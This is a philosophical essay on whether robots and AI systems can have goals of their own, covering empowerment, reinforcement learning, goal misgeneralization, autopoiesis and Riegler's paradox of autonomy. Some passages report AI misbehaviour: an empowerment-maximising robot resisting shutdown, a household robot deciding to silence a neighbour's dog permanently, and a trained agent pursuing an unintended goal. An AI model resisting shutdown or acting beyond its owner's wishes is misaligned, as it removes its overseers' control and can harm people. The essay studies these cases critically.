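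*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*S′*; *A*) = max [*H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*)],

where the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. *H*(*S′*) is the uncertainty about what the sensors will register, and *H*(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Their difference, *I*, is the information that the action carries to the sensors, in bits.

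If the outcome of every action is certain, the remaining uncertainty is zero, and empowerment is log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of distinct outcomes. Take a robot on a grid that can move north, south, east or west and senses its position. In the middle of a room, its four actions have four distinct outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In the north-east corner, trying to move north or east leaves it where it is, so it has three distinct outcomes and an empowerment of about 1.58 bits. If it is boxed in on all sides, every action has the same outcome, and its empowerment is 0.

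A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore leave the corner where a robot with only habits might keep pushing against the wall. Nobody would have to tell it that corners were bad. It would need some ability to predict the effects of its actions, but the formula is the same whether the robot has wheels, legs or wings.

Empowerment can also rise and fall gradually, as adaptivity requires. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge give the example of an agent on a narrow bridge in a strong wind. If the agent has four actions with distinct outcomes, but a gust blows it into the river with probability *q* whatever it does, its empowerment is 2(1 − *q*) bits. With *q* at 0.05 in the middle of the bridge and 0.3 at the edge, the agent has 1.9 bits in the middle and 1.4 at the edge. It can therefore move away from danger before it comes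 to any harm.

Guckelsberger and Salge argue that an agent with this drive can satisfy both of Froese and Ziemke's principles. For adaptivity, they point to cases like the bridge and to simulations in which such agents kept themselves going when energy was scarce. For constitutive autonomy, they argue that maintaining empowerment sustains itself, since an agent that keeps its influence over the world also keeps the ability to maintain that influence. An agent with zero empowerment can do nothing to recover, so they treat zero as the limit of its viability and even as a definition of death. On their account, a robot that maintained its empowerment would also try to stop people from switching it off.

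However, they concede that maximising empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious. The agent's body or surroundings have to do that. They also assume that the boundary between the agent and its world is already fixed, which the formula requires but doesn't explain. Empowerment gives an agent whose existence is already precarious a way to preserve itself, but it leaves unsolved most of what Froese and Ziemke regard as the hard problem, the production of an identity.

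The link between losing empowerment and dying is also weaker than Guckelsberger and Salge suggest. Some bacteria form spores when food runs out, and a spore can do almost nothing for years before it revives. A switched-off robot has no empowerment either, and this does it no harm. If a programmer changed "max" to "min" in the rule for choosing actions, an ordinary robot would try to reduce its empowerment, for example by getting shut in a cupboard, where it would probably last longer than on a busy floor. The same change would be fatal to the hydrogel robot, but because of its hydrogel rather than the formula.

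Even in an agent with something to lose, a drive to keep options open does little to determine what the agent will use those options for. A sheepdog that runs after one sheep gives up the chance to run after another, and a person who marries also has fewer options afterwards. Guckelsberger and Salge say that empowerment guides an agent when it has no more specific goals, and that it may help new drives to form. Empowerment would then leave the agent's specific goals as undetermined as survival does in Di Paolo's argument, and something else would have to explain why the dog prefers sheep.

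### A robot that decides to bake a cake

More specific goals could come from a robot's predictions. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook consider a household robot that has finished its chores. It has learned that its owner likes cake and predicts that a cake would make the owner happy and grateful, so it decides to bake one. Nobody told it to, and it may never have baked before.

In their scheme, the robot has a value function, which estimates how good a situation would be by predicting future rewards. Some rewards come from fixed motives, such as avoiding pain and keeping itself running. Others come from social motives, such as empathy and the wish for acceptance, which people shape by how they respond to the robot. The robot looks for situations with a high predicted value, including ones it has never been in, and adopts the best one as its goal.

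Rolf and Crook distinguish this from ordinary planning, in which a program breaks a goal it was given into smaller ones. A robot that buys eggs because its owner ordered a cake has a new subgoal, but it stays within the owner's plan. A robot that decides on its own to bake a cake goes beyond what anyone planned, which also makes it harder to control. It might notice that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner and decide to silence the dog permanently. Rolf and Crook therefore discuss the consequences of building such robots but do not recommend building them.

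The cake is a new goal, but the robot values it as a way to get the owner's gratitude, and it values gratitude because its designers gave it a wish for acceptance. That history alone doesn't make the goal extrinsic, just as breeding doesn't make a sheepdog's goals extrinsic. But the designers could make the robot avoid gratitude by changing a sign, as with Parisi's hunger input. So the scheme explains where new goals come from much better than it explains why reaching them should matter to the robot.

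### What a history of success can explain

According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a structure's function comes from the history that shaped it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is their function. A heart too weak to pump still has this function, which is why we can say it is failing.

This makes natural selection a strong candidate for the source of the standard of failure that Jonas found missing from cybernetics. It doesn't rely on anyone's experience of being alive or on any principle beyond ordinary biology. *Biological agency*, an article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, rejects the view that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain the agency of organisms. It attributes the phenomena described as agency to complex feedback mechanisms that evolved through natural selection.

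The idea also extends to machines that learn. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares the training of a language model to natural selection, because training preserves the settings that reduce the model's errors. A setting's function is then whatever it did to help reduce those errors. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests that an AI system's purpose might come from its designers' intentions, from some equivalent of its own survival, or from the larger system that it forms with its users, but does not choose between them.

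A heart has a function, but nobody calls it an agent, so having a function isn't enough to have a goal. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only some kinds of training produce goals. In supervised learning, a system produces an answer and then receives the correct one. AlexNet, for example, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it never learned to do one thing for the sake of another.

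In reinforcement learning, a system's actions change its situation, and it receives rewards instead of correct answers. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, a common method moves this estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* the new state, *a′* the best action there and γ a factor that makes later rewards count for less.

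Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching a charger behind a door and 2 points for picking up a sock in the hall, and either reward ends the trial. Opening the door earns nothing. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each estimate moves by the whole error. When the robot first drives from the open door to the charger, its estimate for driving there rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, its estimate for opening it rises to 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9. From then on it prefers opening the door to picking up the sock, even though the sock brings an immediate reward. On Butlin's account, the robot is now an agent with a goal, because it has learned to open the door for what that leads to.

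On this account, a system's history affects whether it is an agent, even when it makes no difference to behaviour. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy every movement of the first. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because the process that shaped it did not depend on the movements' effects. But the first robot would remain an agent even if it were stopped from learning, since its past would still explain what it does.

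Butlin also accepts that if a perfect replica of an adult human emerged by chance from a swamp, it would not be an agent at first, however well it talked. The metabolic view gives a different answer, because a chance replica of a bacterium would need sugar from its first moment and would die without it, even though it had no evolutionary history. This is a reason to think that selection explains why organisms have the needs they do, but that the needs themselves depend on how the organism works now.

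By the same reasoning, a trained robot may have a goal in Butlin's sense without having anything at stake. The charger in the example is worth 10 points because someone assigned it that value. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) propose rethinking how the field defines agency and reward, drawing on open-ended evolution. They also argue that evolutionary processes could plausibly take place inside a living brain. Under natural selection, organisms last by surviving and reproducing, not by earning points that somebody has chosen. A robot whose learned routines competed in that way would have a better claim to a standard of its own than one that collects points, but it would need some way of failing that didn't depend on a score.

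Butlin's test excludes language models that have only learned to predict the next word, because their predictions had no effect on what they read during training. Barandiaran and Almendros also excluded them, using their three conditions. Companies now train some models with reinforcement learning on tasks of many steps. These models learn to take one step for the sake of a later one, so they would probably pass Butlin's test, but they would still fail Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions because they don't produce themselves.

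### Running past the coin

Training can also produce a goal that nobody wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 conference paper cited in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), describes a well-known case. Researchers trained a program to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the program for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end.

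It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had not simply become incompetent. It used these skills to reach the end, which had never brought it any reward without the coin. An observer could predict its movements better by assuming that it was trying to reach the end than by assuming that it wanted the coin.

On Millikan's account, it is hard to tell what the program's goal was. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event throughout training, so the history of success fits either goal. Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem with frogs, which snap at flies and at any other small dark thing that moves past. The frog's ancestors survived because some of those things were flies, but it is unclear whether the frog's goal is to catch flies or small dark things.

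Nobody intended the program to run past the coin. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats a system as more autonomous if it can develop goals that its designer did not deliberately give it, as a cat develops new preferences over its life. The program's unexpected goal would therefore count somewhat towards its autonomy. Autonomy is one of five dimensions in his account, along with how far a system pursues goals, how much it can affect the world without help, how far ahead it plans and whether it acts for reasons.

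But a goal isn't intrinsic just because nobody intended it, as we saw with the light-seeking vehicle that formed by accident. The program neither benefits from reaching the end of the level nor suffers from missing it. If the researchers had trained it with coins in random places, it would probably have learned to look for coins, and nothing in it would have been worse off. In Di Paolo's account, a habit has to maintain whatever produces it, but the program's running didn't maintain the settings that made it run. Those stayed in the computer's memory whether it played or not.

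The case matters to anyone who fears that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't choose. Such systems can cause harm even if they have no stake in what they do, just as a falling roof tile can. An argument that the goals aren't really the systems' own is therefore no reason for their makers to worry less.

### Goals as patterns that observers can predict

Dennett thinks goals do not need the kind of special source that all these accounts propose. He describes several ways of predicting what a system will do. One is to calculate what its parts will do from the laws of physics. Another is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. A third, which he calls the intentional stance, is to work out what the system would do if it had certain beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them.

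Chess programs show why the intentional stance is useful. A player who knows nothing about the code can predict that the program will protect its queen, and often how. Predicting its moves by following the electrons in the processor would take impossibly long, and even the programmers usually can't predict a move from the design. For Dennett, if treating a system as having a goal reliably predicts what it does, it has that goal, and there is no further fact about whether the goal is really its own.

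Dung, who uses Dennett's idea to define the most basic kind of goal, stresses that it concerns objective patterns in behaviour, so a thing doesn't have a goal just because people imagine it does. Supposing that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing to what we can predict. A bacterium does show such a pattern if it keeps moving away from a poison that comes from many different directions. Dung thinks agency involves more than this, so he adds the other dimensions.

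Dennett's view explains well why attempts to say what makes a goal the robot's own never settle the matter. Whatever feature someone proposes, such as a need for repair or a network of habits, a critic can agree that the robot has it and still ask why anything should matter to the robot. Perhaps the critic can always ask this because the question has no content beyond the patterns already described. A sheepdog supports far richer predictions than Braitenberg's vehicle, and on Dennett's view, that richer pattern is what it means for herding to matter to the dog.

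Dennett's view also avoids Butlin's odd conclusion that the robot trained by rewards has goals and its exact copy has none, although no test of their future behaviour could tell them apart. For Dennett, both robots have the same goals. This seems right if we talk about goals to predict what the robots will do next.

However, predicting a system's behavior doesn't always settle which goal it has. During training, observers could have predicted the video game program's behavior equally well by assuming it sought the coin or the right-hand end. The two assumptions led to different predictions only when the coin was moved. Dennett can reply that a goal includes what a system would do in situations that haven't arisen, but a complicated system will always have untested situations, and two observers may reasonably attribute different goals to it. Dennett accepts that in some cases nothing determines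 which observer is right, though this is easier to accept for a program than for a man who wants a glass of water.

A patient who has become completely paralysed is also a harder case for Dennett than a chess program, because he does nothing that an observer could predict by supposing that he is thirsty. Dennett could appeal to what the patient would do if he recovered, or to his brain activity. But the patient seems to be thirsty now, and claims about what he would do seem to be true because he is thirsty, rather than the other way round.

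Those who demand self-production can accept nearly everything Dennett says about prediction. They would add that it settles whether a system behaves as if it had a goal, which the thermostat example had already partly settled. Suppose someone builds a steel robot that imitates the hydrogel one. As long as there is rain, both go from puddle to puddle, and an observer predicts both by supposing that they want water. In a long drought, both search until the ground is dry everywhere. Then the hydrogel robot cracks, and the steel one keeps searching. A follower of Jonas would say that water had mattered only to the hydrogel robot, and Dennett would ask what this adds to the fact that it cracked.

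## Two disputed steps: from persistence to value, and from value to ownership

Dennett and the followers of Jonas can agree about why the hydrogel robot cracked, but not about whether water mattered to it. To show that water did matter, someone has to argue first that things can be good or bad for a system because it keeps itself going, and then that the resulting goals belong to the system, not to its designer or to one of its habits. People who think intrinsic goals come from metabolism need both arguments, and so do people who think they come from habits.

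### What is good for a candle flame?

A candle flame keeps itself alight partly by vaporising its own wax. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) quotes the psychologist Mark Bickhard, who adds that the flame's heat makes the air rise, which carries away waste gases and draws in fresh oxygen.

A simple model shows how far the likeness to an organism goes. Let *T* be the flame's temperature above that of the room. Suppose that burning adds 1,400 degrees a second while *T* is above 300 and nothing when it is lower, and that the flame loses heat at a rate *kT*. Then

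d*T*/d*t* = *H*(*T*) − *kT*,

where *H* is either 1,400 or 0. In still air *k* is 1, and the flame settles at 1,400 degrees. If a draught raises *k* to 5, the flame cools towards 280. A draught that lasts half a second brings it down to about 370, and it recovers. After about 0.8 seconds it drops below 300 and goes out.

So the flame is precarious, resists small disturbances and has a limit of viability. If keeping itself going were enough to make things good or bad for it, wax would be good for the flame and draughts bad. But *Living systems*, an article on autopoiesis, points out in its opening lines that nobody says a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. The equation has two stable states, at 1,400 degrees and at room temperature, and nothing in it makes burning better than being out.

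If we accept that draughts are bad for flames, then "bad for" means only "likely to end", and a landslide is also bad for a puddle. Anyone who wants the phrase to mean more has to say what a bacterium has that a flame lacks. Weber and Varela answered that a bacterium makes its own boundary.

### The missing beneficiary

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that this answer isn't enough. His counterexample is autocatalysis, in which molecules speed up one another's production. Molecule A helps make B, B helps make C, and C helps make more A. The set keeps producing itself, much as an autopoietic system does, but he sees no purpose in it.

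Maturana and Varela excluded such sets because they don't produce their own container. García-Valdecasas finds this somewhat arbitrary, since Varela also held that processes define a living system, whatever materials carry them out. This objection seems hasty, because a membrane is more than a material. It keeps the molecules close enough together to react, and without it a cell's chemistry would soon stop.

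García-Valdecasas's stronger objection is that nothing benefits from the cycle. The new molecules of A are different from the old ones, so the old ones gain nothing by producing them. He also denies that the type of molecule or the set as a whole benefits, because he regards both as abstractions. He holds that a process has a purpose only if it happens for the good of some individual, and that putting a wall around the molecules doesn't explain why the result should have a good of its own.

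García-Valdecasas also warns against confusing what something makes possible with what it is for. Hearts make both circulation and heart attacks possible. Millikan identified the heart's function by its history, but García-Valdecasas thinks only circulation is the heart's function because only circulation benefits the animal. If he is right, we can't use the functions of an animal's parts to explain what benefits it, because we need to know what benefits the animal to identify those functions.

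### Networks of constraints

Mossio and Bich propose a more demanding requirement than circular production. They begin with the water cycle, in which the sea feeds clouds, clouds produce rain, and rain feeds rivers that run back to the sea. Because each stage helps produce the next, some philosophers have concluded that the cycle has a purpose. Mossio and Bich disagree because the cycle doesn't produce the conditions that direct it. The slope of the land determines where a river runs, and although the river wears away its bed, water would still circulate without that erosion.

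Mossio and Bich call something like the slope a constraint, meaning a structure that channels a process without being used up by it. An enzyme is also a constraint, because it speeds up a reaction between other molecules and is still there afterwards. In an organism, the constraints depend on one another, as the heart and lungs do, which Mossio and Bich call closure of constraints. They argue that a system organised in this way helps to determine the conditions of its own existence, while the water cycle only follows conditions set by the land. The system's goal is then to maintain those conditions, whereas a knife's goal is not to maintain itself.

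This works well for the water cycle but less well for the flame. Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about whether a flame produces a constraint on itself. They concede that if it does, the flame has a minimal intrinsic purpose, although its parts have no functions. They think closure itself probably occurs only in living things and chemical systems very close to them.

A critic can find something like closure even in a candle. Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle that the air rising past a flame cools the outside of the wax and leaves a raised rim. The rim holds the pool of melted wax, which feeds the flame, and the flame keeps the air rising. The rim and the air current are constraints that help maintain each other. Mossio and Bich could reply that a candlemaker supplied the wax and the wick, whereas a cell makes most of its own constraints. That is true,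 but it makes the difference between a flame and a cell one of degree.

Even perfect closure wouldn't settle the question of value. Mossio and Bich write that a system with closure must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, and they treat this as the source of its norms. But a block of ice must also stay below 0°C or melt, and it doesn't follow that lasting is good for the ice. García-Valdecasas similarly objects that closure doesn't explain who benefits, and that its defenders assume a direction towards some good without deriving it.

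### Two processes that hold each other back

García-Valdecasas prefers a theory by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who asks how a system could avoid using up what it depends on. A candle flame uses up its wax as fast as conditions allow. Deacon imagines a simple chemical system, the autogen, that doesn't use up what sustains it.

1. A set of molecules speed up one another's production, as in García-Valdecasas's example.
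2. The reactions also produce another kind of molecule, which tends to assemble into a shell.
3. Shells form most readily where the reactions are fastest, so they tend to enclose the molecules that produce them. This stops the reactions before they use up all the raw material nearby.
4. If something breaks a shell where there is raw material, the reactions start again and rebuild it.

The shell keeps the molecules from drifting apart, and only the reactions make new shells. García-Valdecasas argues that the shell and the reactions together form an individual that works against its own dissolution, and that this individual is the missing beneficiary.

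He considers the objection that the theory assumes the benefit it was meant to explain. He replies that the self is the tendency to return to the state that preserves that tendency, so the benefit has a physical definition. This identifies a possible beneficiary, but it doesn't show that this self gains anything by returning to that state, any more than the marble gains by rolling back into its hollow. The autogen persists in a different way from the flame, but that difference doesn't show that persisting is good for it.

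*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) compares the autogen with two other minimal models, one of them autopoietic. It suggests that a system can follow a norm in a basic way by using some gradient in its surroundings as a stand-in for value. A bacterium might do this when it swims towards higher concentrations of sugar. The suggestion explains how such a system could make mistakes, since a stand-in can mislead it, as saccharin does. But the paper requires the system's use of the gradient to be truly self-directed, and critics say a robot lacks that property.

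### Does a nervous tic have a goal?

A man who clears his throat whenever he is nervous slightly irritates its lining each time, and the irritation makes him want to clear it again. If he stopped for a month, his throat would heal and the tic might disappear. The tic is therefore precarious and keeps itself going.

By García-Valdecasas's standard, the tic has no goal because nothing benefits from it. The man gets a sore throat, and one cough gains nothing by leading to another, just as one molecule of A gains nothing by leading to more. A defender of habits can reply that the habit also includes an irritated throat and strengthened nerve connections, which last from one cough to the next and are particular things, just as a cell is. This answers the objection that "the habit" is only an abstraction, but we still have no reason to think the irritation benefits from continuing.

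By Mossio and Bich's standard, the irritated lining could count as a constraint, since it influences what the man does and one cough doesn't use it up. The coughing also renews it. But the tic doesn't build the lungs, vocal cords and nerves it needs, just as a river doesn't make the hills. The tic is closest to the candle flame and has at most the minimal purpose that Mossio and Bich reluctantly allow a flame.

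A better case for a habit would have to show that it belongs to a unit that doesn't depend on how an observer divides up the man's behaviour. It would also have to show that the system responds when the habit is in danger. A man who loses his throat tic during a relaxing holiday does nothing to bring it back, while a smoker who runs out of cigarettes goes out in the rain to buy more. Finally, it would have to give a reason to call the habit's continuation good, which the smoker's trip to the shop doesn't provide.

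### Does metabolism do any better?

A bacterium meets the first two of these requirements more clearly than any habit does. Its membrane separates it from its surroundings, and it changes how it swims as conditions improve or worsen. It is much harder to see why metabolism gives us a reason to call its own continuation good. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* borrows an example from the philosopher Philippe Huneman, who points out that the laws of physics explain a healthy chick and a fatally malformed one equally well, so physics alone gives no basis for saying that either has gone wrong.

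The malformed chick won't live, but that may not be why it counts as a failure, because survival isn't obviously the standard even for organisms. Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to breed, their bodies break down on the way, and nearly all die soon after they spawn. A salmon that stayed at sea would live longer, yet a biologist would hardly call it more successful. An account like Mossio and Bich's might include reproduction in the organisation that must persist, but then something other than the individual's survival would help determine what counts as good.

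The gap between persistence and value is plainer in the case of a tumour. Its cells metabolise, repair themselves and respond to shortages of oxygen, often by causing new blood vessels to grow towards them. Chemotherapy is bad for the tumour in the sense that it may destroy it, but few people think that this matters to the tumour, or that a doctor should weigh the tumour's interests against the patient's. If metabolism alone were enough for things to matter to the tumour, it would be hard to see why a doctor should disregard its interests.

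Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) reject the search for norms in isolated organisms. Their argument, in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it takes to follow a rule. A person can follow a rule only if there is a difference between following it and merely seeming to, and on one reading of Wittgenstein, this difference depends on a shared practice in which people correct one another. *The only wrong cell is the dead one* develops this criticism, calling it "deeply paradoxical" to attribute norms to agents that aren't social. It proposes explaining some living processes by organisms' dispositions instead. A bacterium that swims towards saccharine would then just be doing what bacteria tend to do.

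Enactive researchers, by contrast, see social norms as continuous with an organism's norm of keeping itself alive, as Mojica (2021) explains in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*. The Wittgensteinian argument is convincing about rules, but less so about needs. A hungry newborn isn't following a rule, and its hunger would be bad for it even if nobody was there to correct it. If the argument did apply to every kind of value, metabolism would no longer be special, and a robot that corrected people and was corrected by them might have a better claim to norms than a bacterium.

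Some defenders of the metabolic view don't try to derive value from anything more basic. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* observes that enactive accounts use purpose to explain other things and never treat it as something that needs explaining. This is a reasonable way to study animals, since biologists need some starting assumptions. But it can't be used to exclude robots, because assuming that living things have purposes doesn't show whether only living things have them.

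Metabolism therefore gives us a clearer unit and better examples of regulation than habits do, but not a better argument that persistence gives rise to value. To show otherwise, its defenders would need either an argument that applies to bacteria but not to tumours, or a reason to accept that things matter to tumours too.

### The problem of origin

Even if a robot's habits make some things good or bad, the resulting goals might still seem to belong to the engineer, who chose the mechanism that forms those habits.

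Breeders selected sheepdogs for herding, but herding still matters to the dogs. Evolution and upbringing shape people's goals too. A mother may decide that her four-year-old daughter will play the violin, but if the daughter still plays every evening at thirty and would be miserable without it, playing has become her own goal.

The daughter could also give up the violin, and some philosophers would say that this is what makes the goal her own. They use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to decide one's own goals. *Fully Autonomous AI* reports a common view that an artificial agent can't rationally change its final goal, because doing so would make the goal harder to achieve. A robot built to collect stamps would collect fewer if it came to prefer coins. The paper argues that this view depends on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. Even if the view were right, it wouldn't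 be a reason to require metabolism, since a bacterium can't reconsider its interest in sugar either.

Another way to exclude robots is to define an autonomous system as one that nobody designed. *Emergence of Autonomy in Contemporary Artificial Agents* describes a similar problem in an argument that robots can't be truly autonomous. The commentary accepts that the conclusion is sound but says it seems to follow simply from the definitions.

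The origin problem therefore favours Di Paolo's view. If a robot's own history makes a real contribution to its goals, the designer's choice of mechanism doesn't settle whose goals they are. Engineers could measure this contribution by building many identical robots and running them in different places. If all of them developed the same habits, the design would have determined the result. If a robot had ten independent habits that could each take two forms, its history would determine which of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations it developed.

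Variety alone wouldn't show that the robots' goals are their own, since a shuffled pack of cards also has an order that nobody chose. The engineers would have to test whether each robot kept its own habits when they moved it to another robot's surroundings. They would also have to stop adjusting the robots. An engineer who can rewrite a robot's habits overnight still controls its goals, wherever they came from, whereas the violinist's mother can only urge her daughter to switch to the cello.

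### The problem of the bearer

A cleaning robot might form a habit of polishing one patch of the kitchen floor. The habit gets stronger each time the robot polishes, until the robot wears out its brushes and burns out a motor. As with smoking, what sustains the habit harms the system that has it. It would therefore be odd to call the polishing the robot's goal just because the habit maintained itself.

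In *Organic Powers*, the metaphysician Matthew Tugby examines a theory that might connect the two. On this theory, organisms are the things whose powers are directed at themselves, so that whatever has the power also undergoes its effect. A knife's power to cut changes the bread, while a tree's power to grow changes the tree. Tugby finds the approach promising. But the polishing robot also changes itself, both when it strengthens its connections and when it wears out its brushes, so knowing that an effect stays within a system doesn't tell us whether it is good for the system.

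The barnacle *Sacculina* grows inside a crab and pushes out a sac of eggs where the crab would carry its own brood. Infected crabs, including males, then clean and protect the sac. Someone who watched only a crab's behaviour might conclude that it had the goal of raising these young. We can tell that the crab is serving the barnacle because the two animals have separate bodies, and the crab's care helps to maintain and reproduce only the barnacle's.

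For polishing to be the robot's own goal, it would have to help maintain something larger than itself. The obvious candidate is the network of habits that Barandiaran and Rama describe. Polishing might take the robot past its charger or clear the way for its other routines, and those routines might make the robot stop polishing before its brushes wore out. The polishing habit would then both support the network and depend on it.

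But this network would still not be quite the same thing as the robot. If it didn't include maintaining the motors and brushes, the network might persist while the body fell apart. Engineers could also copy it into another robot and scrap the original. We would then have to say that the goal belonged to the network rather than to the robot running it.

In an animal, the same living body feeds the nerves, repairs the muscles and carries out the habits, and they all die together. The bearer problem therefore favours the metabolic view, at least for existing robots. An experiment could change this. Researchers could remove a robot's habits one at a time and record what happened to the rest. If losing any one weakened the others, and the robot responded by rebuilding what it had lost, the habits would form a unit that didn't depend on an observer. If that unit also included the routines that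 kept the body working, there would be little reason to distinguish the unit's good from the robot's.

### The problem of the stake

Even a robot with a single, well-integrated way of life might have nothing to lose. Haselager (2007), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, approaches this issue by distinguishing two senses of autonomy. Roboticists usually mean that a machine can carry out tasks without help, while philosophers mean that someone can choose their own goals. Haselager thinks both leave out what makes a goal one's own. He suggests that goals belong to a system because it has a body that continually works to keep itself stable.

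A two-legged robot makes many small corrections every second to stay upright, but it doesn't need them to continue existing. If someone switches it off on Friday and lays it on the floor, it will be the same robot on Monday. If Haselager's criterion is to distinguish an animal from such a machine, the stability it requires has to be the body's continued existence, maintained by the body's own activity.

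However, some animals can also stop and start again. A North American wood frog freezes in winter until it stops breathing and its heart stops, then thaws and revives in spring. We still think food matters to it in summer. Deacon's autogen is an even clearer case, since an intact one does nothing until something breaks it open. So a system that can be restarted may still have something at stake while it is running.

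The critic may really mean that a robot can be restored even after it has been destroyed, if someone kept a copy, whereas a frog that freezes too deeply is dead for good. But suppose two identical robots have formed the same habits, and an engineer has a copy of one of them. It would be odd if the habits mattered less to that robot because of a copy it had never encountered. Likewise, starving would still be bad for a dog even if scientists could rebuild it from a record of its body after it died.

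Toothache raises a further doubt. A dentist can often cure it completely, and the patient may lose nothing permanent, yet it is bad while it lasts because it hurts. Perhaps our clearest examples of things that matter to animals depend on feeling, and precariousness seems important only because the precarious systems we know best can also feel. Jonas would probably not have separated precariousness from feeling, since he relied on people's experience of their own need. But if feeling is what counts, someone who wants to exclude robots has to show that they can't feel, and the fact that a robot has a backup copy doesn't show this.

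At present the problem of the stake favours the metabolic view, because ordinary robots don't have to do anything to go on existing. It is a weaker objection to habits in general. Engineers could store a robot's habits in something like Pask's metal threads, which could dissolve when the current stopped, and keep no copy. They could then test whether the robot learned to protect its way of life by avoiding long interruptions, for example by going to its charger early. The test wouldn't show whether losing that way of life would be bad for the robot. That depends on whether something can be bad for a system that feels nothing, and nobody has yet provided an argument that settles this, though Dennett would say there is no further fact to find.

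### Machines with other things to do

If engineers did solve these problems, they might not want the robots they got. Riegler (2008), in *The paradox of autonomy*, points out that household robots need more independence than factory robots because people are unpredictable. He distinguishes a system's freedom to choose the steps towards a given goal from its autonomy to pursue its own purposes. A robot lawnmower that plans its own route has the first kind. Riegler expects that designers who keep asking for more autonomy will end up with the second kind, in machines that no longer do what people want.

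His argument depends on a difference between how engineers and animals judge behaviour. An engineer looks at what the lawnmower does to the grass, while an animal acts to change what it senses, for example by drinking until it no longer feels thirsty. A command can trigger a change in a system that works this way, but the system's organisation determines what that change is. When someone shouts "Come here!", one dog may come running and another may hide under the sofa.

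Riegler compares the problem to domesticating animals. According to figures he takes from the biologist Jared Diamond, people have succeeded with only 14 of 148 species of mammal. Zebras are too bad-tempered, and gazelles panic too easily. Robots might be even harder to domesticate because they don't share our evolutionary history.

This is a conflict of interests more than a paradox. A system's goals can be its own without being opposed to ours, as a guide dog shows. Shepherds and riders succeed partly because they can offer their animals the food, company or rest they want. A robot with needs might be easier to bargain with than one with only habits, since its owner could provide water or electricity. Riegler's warning is strongest for machines whose goals are unrelated to anything people can give them.

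Disobedience also isn't good evidence that a robot has goals of its own, as the example of the jammed washing machine showed. Müller (2012), in *Autonomous cognitive systems in real-world environments*, notes that a system's behaviour can surprise even its makers when many factors combine in complicated ways. Nor does obedience show that a robot lacks its own goals, since sheepdogs have goals of their own and still obey. Riegler's paradox therefore favours neither metabolism nor habits.

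Riegler also shows how little we can learn about a mechanism from its behaviour. He calculates that even a box with four inputs, four internal states and four outputs could have more than 4 billion wirings. This is a serious obstacle to studying a horse, but researchers can look inside a robot, save its exact state, delete a habit and run the same afternoon again. That would make it far easier to find out which habits depend on one another and what the robot does to protect them. But researchers could also always restore the robot's habits, so the access that makes its goals easier to study also makes it easier to doubt that the robot has anything to lose.
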